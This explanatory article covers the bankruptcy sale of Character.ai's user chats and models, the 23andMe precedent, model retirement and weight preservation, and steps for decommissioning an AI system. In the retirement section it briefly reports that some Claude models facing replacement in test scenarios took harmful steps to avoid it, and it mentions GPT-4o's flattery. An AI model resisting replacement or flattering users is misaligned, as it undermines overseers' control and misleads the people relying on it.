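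The chats belong to more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they come with each user's profile, IP address, possibly other location data, and a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and physicians.

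Character.ai has far more US accounts than monthly users worldwide, so millions of those accounts are probably dormant. If the company had deleted the chats of users inactive for a year, it would have had much less to sell.

### The promises to users

In its privacy policy, Character.ai told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The policy also allowed the company to transfer this information if the business was sold. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It noted that Character.ai had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while looking for a buyer, and asked the company to show what it had promised in earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes.

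The chatbot was less ambiguous when asked whether conversations were private. It answered that it would share nothing without the user's explicit permission. Someone deciding whether to mention a suicidal thought would be more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the company's policy, even though the chatbot's answer is not policy.

### US rules on selling personal data in bankruptcy

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data only if the company's privacy policy prohibited transferring it to outsiders. In that case, the company has two ways to sell:

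- It can show that the sale is consistent with the policy.
- It can ask the court to approve the sale after a hearing. The court must first have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, consider the circumstances of the sale, and find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

The policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy is the one that counts. For Character.ai, that is the July 2026 version, even for a user who joined in 2023 and never saw it. A company that expects to fail therefore has a reason to loosen its policy before filing, which helps explain the US Trustee's interest in the earlier versions.

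The ombudsman is an independent adviser who examines how a sale would affect consumers' privacy and suggests alternatives or conditions. The court does not have to follow the advice. In Character.ai's case, the court granted the states' request for an ombudsman, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement for Oregon's attorney general. The US Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

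### The precedent of 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 while holding DNA data from about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, then outbid Regeneron with an offer of $305 million.

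More than 30 states objected, mainly over privacy. The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's promises. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out his three proposals, from strictest to weakest:

1. 23andMe asks each customer for express consent before transferring the data.
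2. The buyer takes the data but does not use them until the customer consents.
3. 23andMe notifies customers of the sale and reminds them that they can delete their data.

The judge approved the sale on 27 June 2025 without requiring customers' consent. He found that it complied with the company's privacy policy, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*. In every version of the policy since 2007, the company had warned customers that it might sell their data with the business, and that the policy would then bind the buyer. The court later refused to pause the sale while California appealed, and the sale closed in July.

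The states did win an important point of law. 23andMe had argued that bankruptcy law overrides state genetic privacy laws. The judge found nothing in the Bankruptcy Code to suggest that such laws should be unenforceable "merely because a debtor or a trustee is the seller", according to Chapter11Cases' *Court Approves 23andMe Sale to Founder's Non-Profit for $305 Million*.

Customers could also delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million of them, roughly one in eight, did so between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing. TTAM agreed to preserve the right to delete, keep the old privacy policy, give no personal data to insurers and set up an independent privacy board.

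### How Character.ai differs

The 23andMe decision favours Character.ai on the question of the policy, since Character.ai's policy also allowed a transfer with the business. A Delaware judge does not have to follow a Missouri judge's decision but could easily apply its reasoning.

The buyers are very different, though. Wojcicki had run 23andMe for years, and TTAM promised in its contract to keep the old protections. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contains no privacy or safety commitments for the period after the sale, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. In it, Character.ai made promises about users' consent and age checks, but these lapse when the sale closes. The contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and frees the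 buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to those terms, arguing that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, use the chats however it liked and sell them again. They also cited the federal law that forbids companies to share data about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. In October, 39 states and the District had set nine conditions for any buyer. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the company's draft contract. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

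Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it explained that the information has to move with the platform so that users can still open their accounts, characters and old chats. This is reasonable, because many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for two years. But it only justifies storing the chats for the users' benefit, not letting the buyer use them for advertising.

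In the same announcement, the company made a large concession by excluding the accounts of users under 18, and their associated data, from the transfer to the buyer. This may not protect children who gave a false birth date, since their accounts may look like those of adults. It may also miss someone who joined at 15 and is now 18, whose adult account may be full of a teenager's conversations, which the states had specifically asked the court to exclude.

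It is also unclear what will happen to the remaining accounts. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy, but states are investigating whether the chatbots harmed minors, and the chats in those accounts may be the best evidence. The company would have to keep at least the relevant chats until the investigations end, and somebody would have to pay to store them securely after the business closes.

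Excluding the accounts from the sale does not change the models, which are also being sold. Character.ai has disclosed that it trains on users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale of data and models until it knows how the company built them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW. This would be severe, because the app may be worth little without its models and the creditors would receive less. But the court could find out how many models are affected. According to the states, Character.ai told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

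The sale is not yet final. Judge Brendan Shannon will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both deals around 31 December. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform. The judge could still add privacy duties to the order, although the November contract does not require the buyer to accept obligations it has not agreed to. Users who want their chats deleted would be wise to ask before the sale closes.

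### Retiring models that still work

Companies also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons, such as freeing the chips they run on. They can do this without destroying the model, because storing its weights is cheap compared with running it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and costs around $50 a month in ordinary cloud storage.

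Anthropic made this a policy in November 2025. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models. It gave four reasons:

- Some users value a particular model and lose something when it disappears.
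- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful steps to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that a less final form of retirement will make this less likely.
- Models might have interests that matter morally, although Anthropic considers this speculative.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Some users signed petitions, and some described the model as a friend or partner they were losing.

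It is hard to say how much this reaction should count. GPT-4o's flattery led to the rollback of April 2025, and some of the attachment may have come from the same tendency to please. Families have also sued OpenAI over deaths they connect with the model. Those lawsuits are a reason to stop offering GPT-4o but also to keep its weights, since experts may need to test how it responded to people in distress.

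Old weights are also useful for reproducing faults. If a hospital discovers in 2028 that a model misread scans in 2026, engineers need the version that misread them to rerun the scans and reproduce the error. The developer's saved test results will not help much if nobody tested for that fault.

The main reasons to destroy a retired model's weights are the risk of theft and the personal data they may contain. A stolen model can be misused years after its retirement, and a company may guard an archive less carefully than the models it sells. If the model memorised personal data, the archive is another copy of that data. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the weights, storing them offline and requiring two people to unlock them, but these measures don't satisfy a person's right to have their data erased. If destroying the model is the only way to respect that right, the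 right has to take priority over a general promise to preserve models.

For most retired models, keeping one well-protected copy seems better than keeping none, because destruction is permanent and storage costs so little. Models trained on unlawfully obtained data are the clearest exception. As Character.ai's bankruptcy shows, Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. If a developer fails, creditors can ask the court to sell its archive of old models.

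### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that has published a model's weights can't retire the model. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it without any connection to the developer and pass it on to others. The developer can remove the official copy, warn users about a fault, publish a better version and change the licence for future downloads, but it has no list of who holds the old copies and can't switch them off. This is why Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still in use long after its removal from Hugging Face.

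The safeguards therefore have to come before publication. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a risk-management profile that adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose AI models. NIST asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems without increasing risks. For developers who plan to publish weights, the profile recommends a staged release. The developer first offers the model through a channel it controls, such as an API, where it can still correct or withdraw the model. It publishes the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and it is confident it can manage the risks.

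Staged release can't reveal every kind of misuse, because some kinds become possible only when people can retrain the model. The permanence of downloaded models also has advantages for honest users. A clinic keeps its copy when the developer goes bankrupt, and a researcher can repeat an experiment ten years later.

### Steps for shutting down a system

The OECD asks that people be able to decommission a harmful system safely, but leaves the procedure open. The order of the steps matters, because some of them can't be undone. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples replaces its X-ray system:

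1. **Stop using the system.** The hospital sets a date, tells staff and the supplier, and exports anything it still needs. On the day, it checks that no scan is still waiting in the old queue, where no doctor would see it. It also looks for other programs that rely on the system's output.
2. **Revoke access.** It cancels the accounts, keys and tokens of staff, connected programs and the supplier's maintenance team. A few named people keep limited access for the remaining steps. In an emergency, such as a break-in, this step comes first.
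3. **Settle legal holds.** Before anyone deletes anything, the hospital's lawyers list all open complaints, lawsuits and investigations. If a patient's family has complained about a missed collapsed lung, the hospital moves the image, the log entries and the model's output to a separate store. It asks the supplier to keep the version of the model that read the scan.
4. **Delete or transfer the data.** The original X-rays stay in the patients' medical records. The hospital deletes the AI system's own copies, notes when the backups will expire, and obtains written confirmation that the supplier has done the same. If another company takes over any personal data, the contract should bind it to the existing privacy terms, and patients should hear about the transfer while they can still exercise their rights.
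5. **Dispose of the weights.** The hospital wipes its installed copy. The supplier decides whether to archive the model or destroy it, including old checkpoints and copies on engineers' machines. If it archives the model, it records who may unlock it, for what purpose, and when it will review the decision.
6. **Keep the required records.** The supplier keeps the technical documentation for the period the law prescribes, which may run for years after the last scan. Both organisations keep the logs they still need, and a list of what they deleted, when, by what method and who approved it. The list should identify files by number or hash, since patients' names would put back some of the information that the hospital had just removed.
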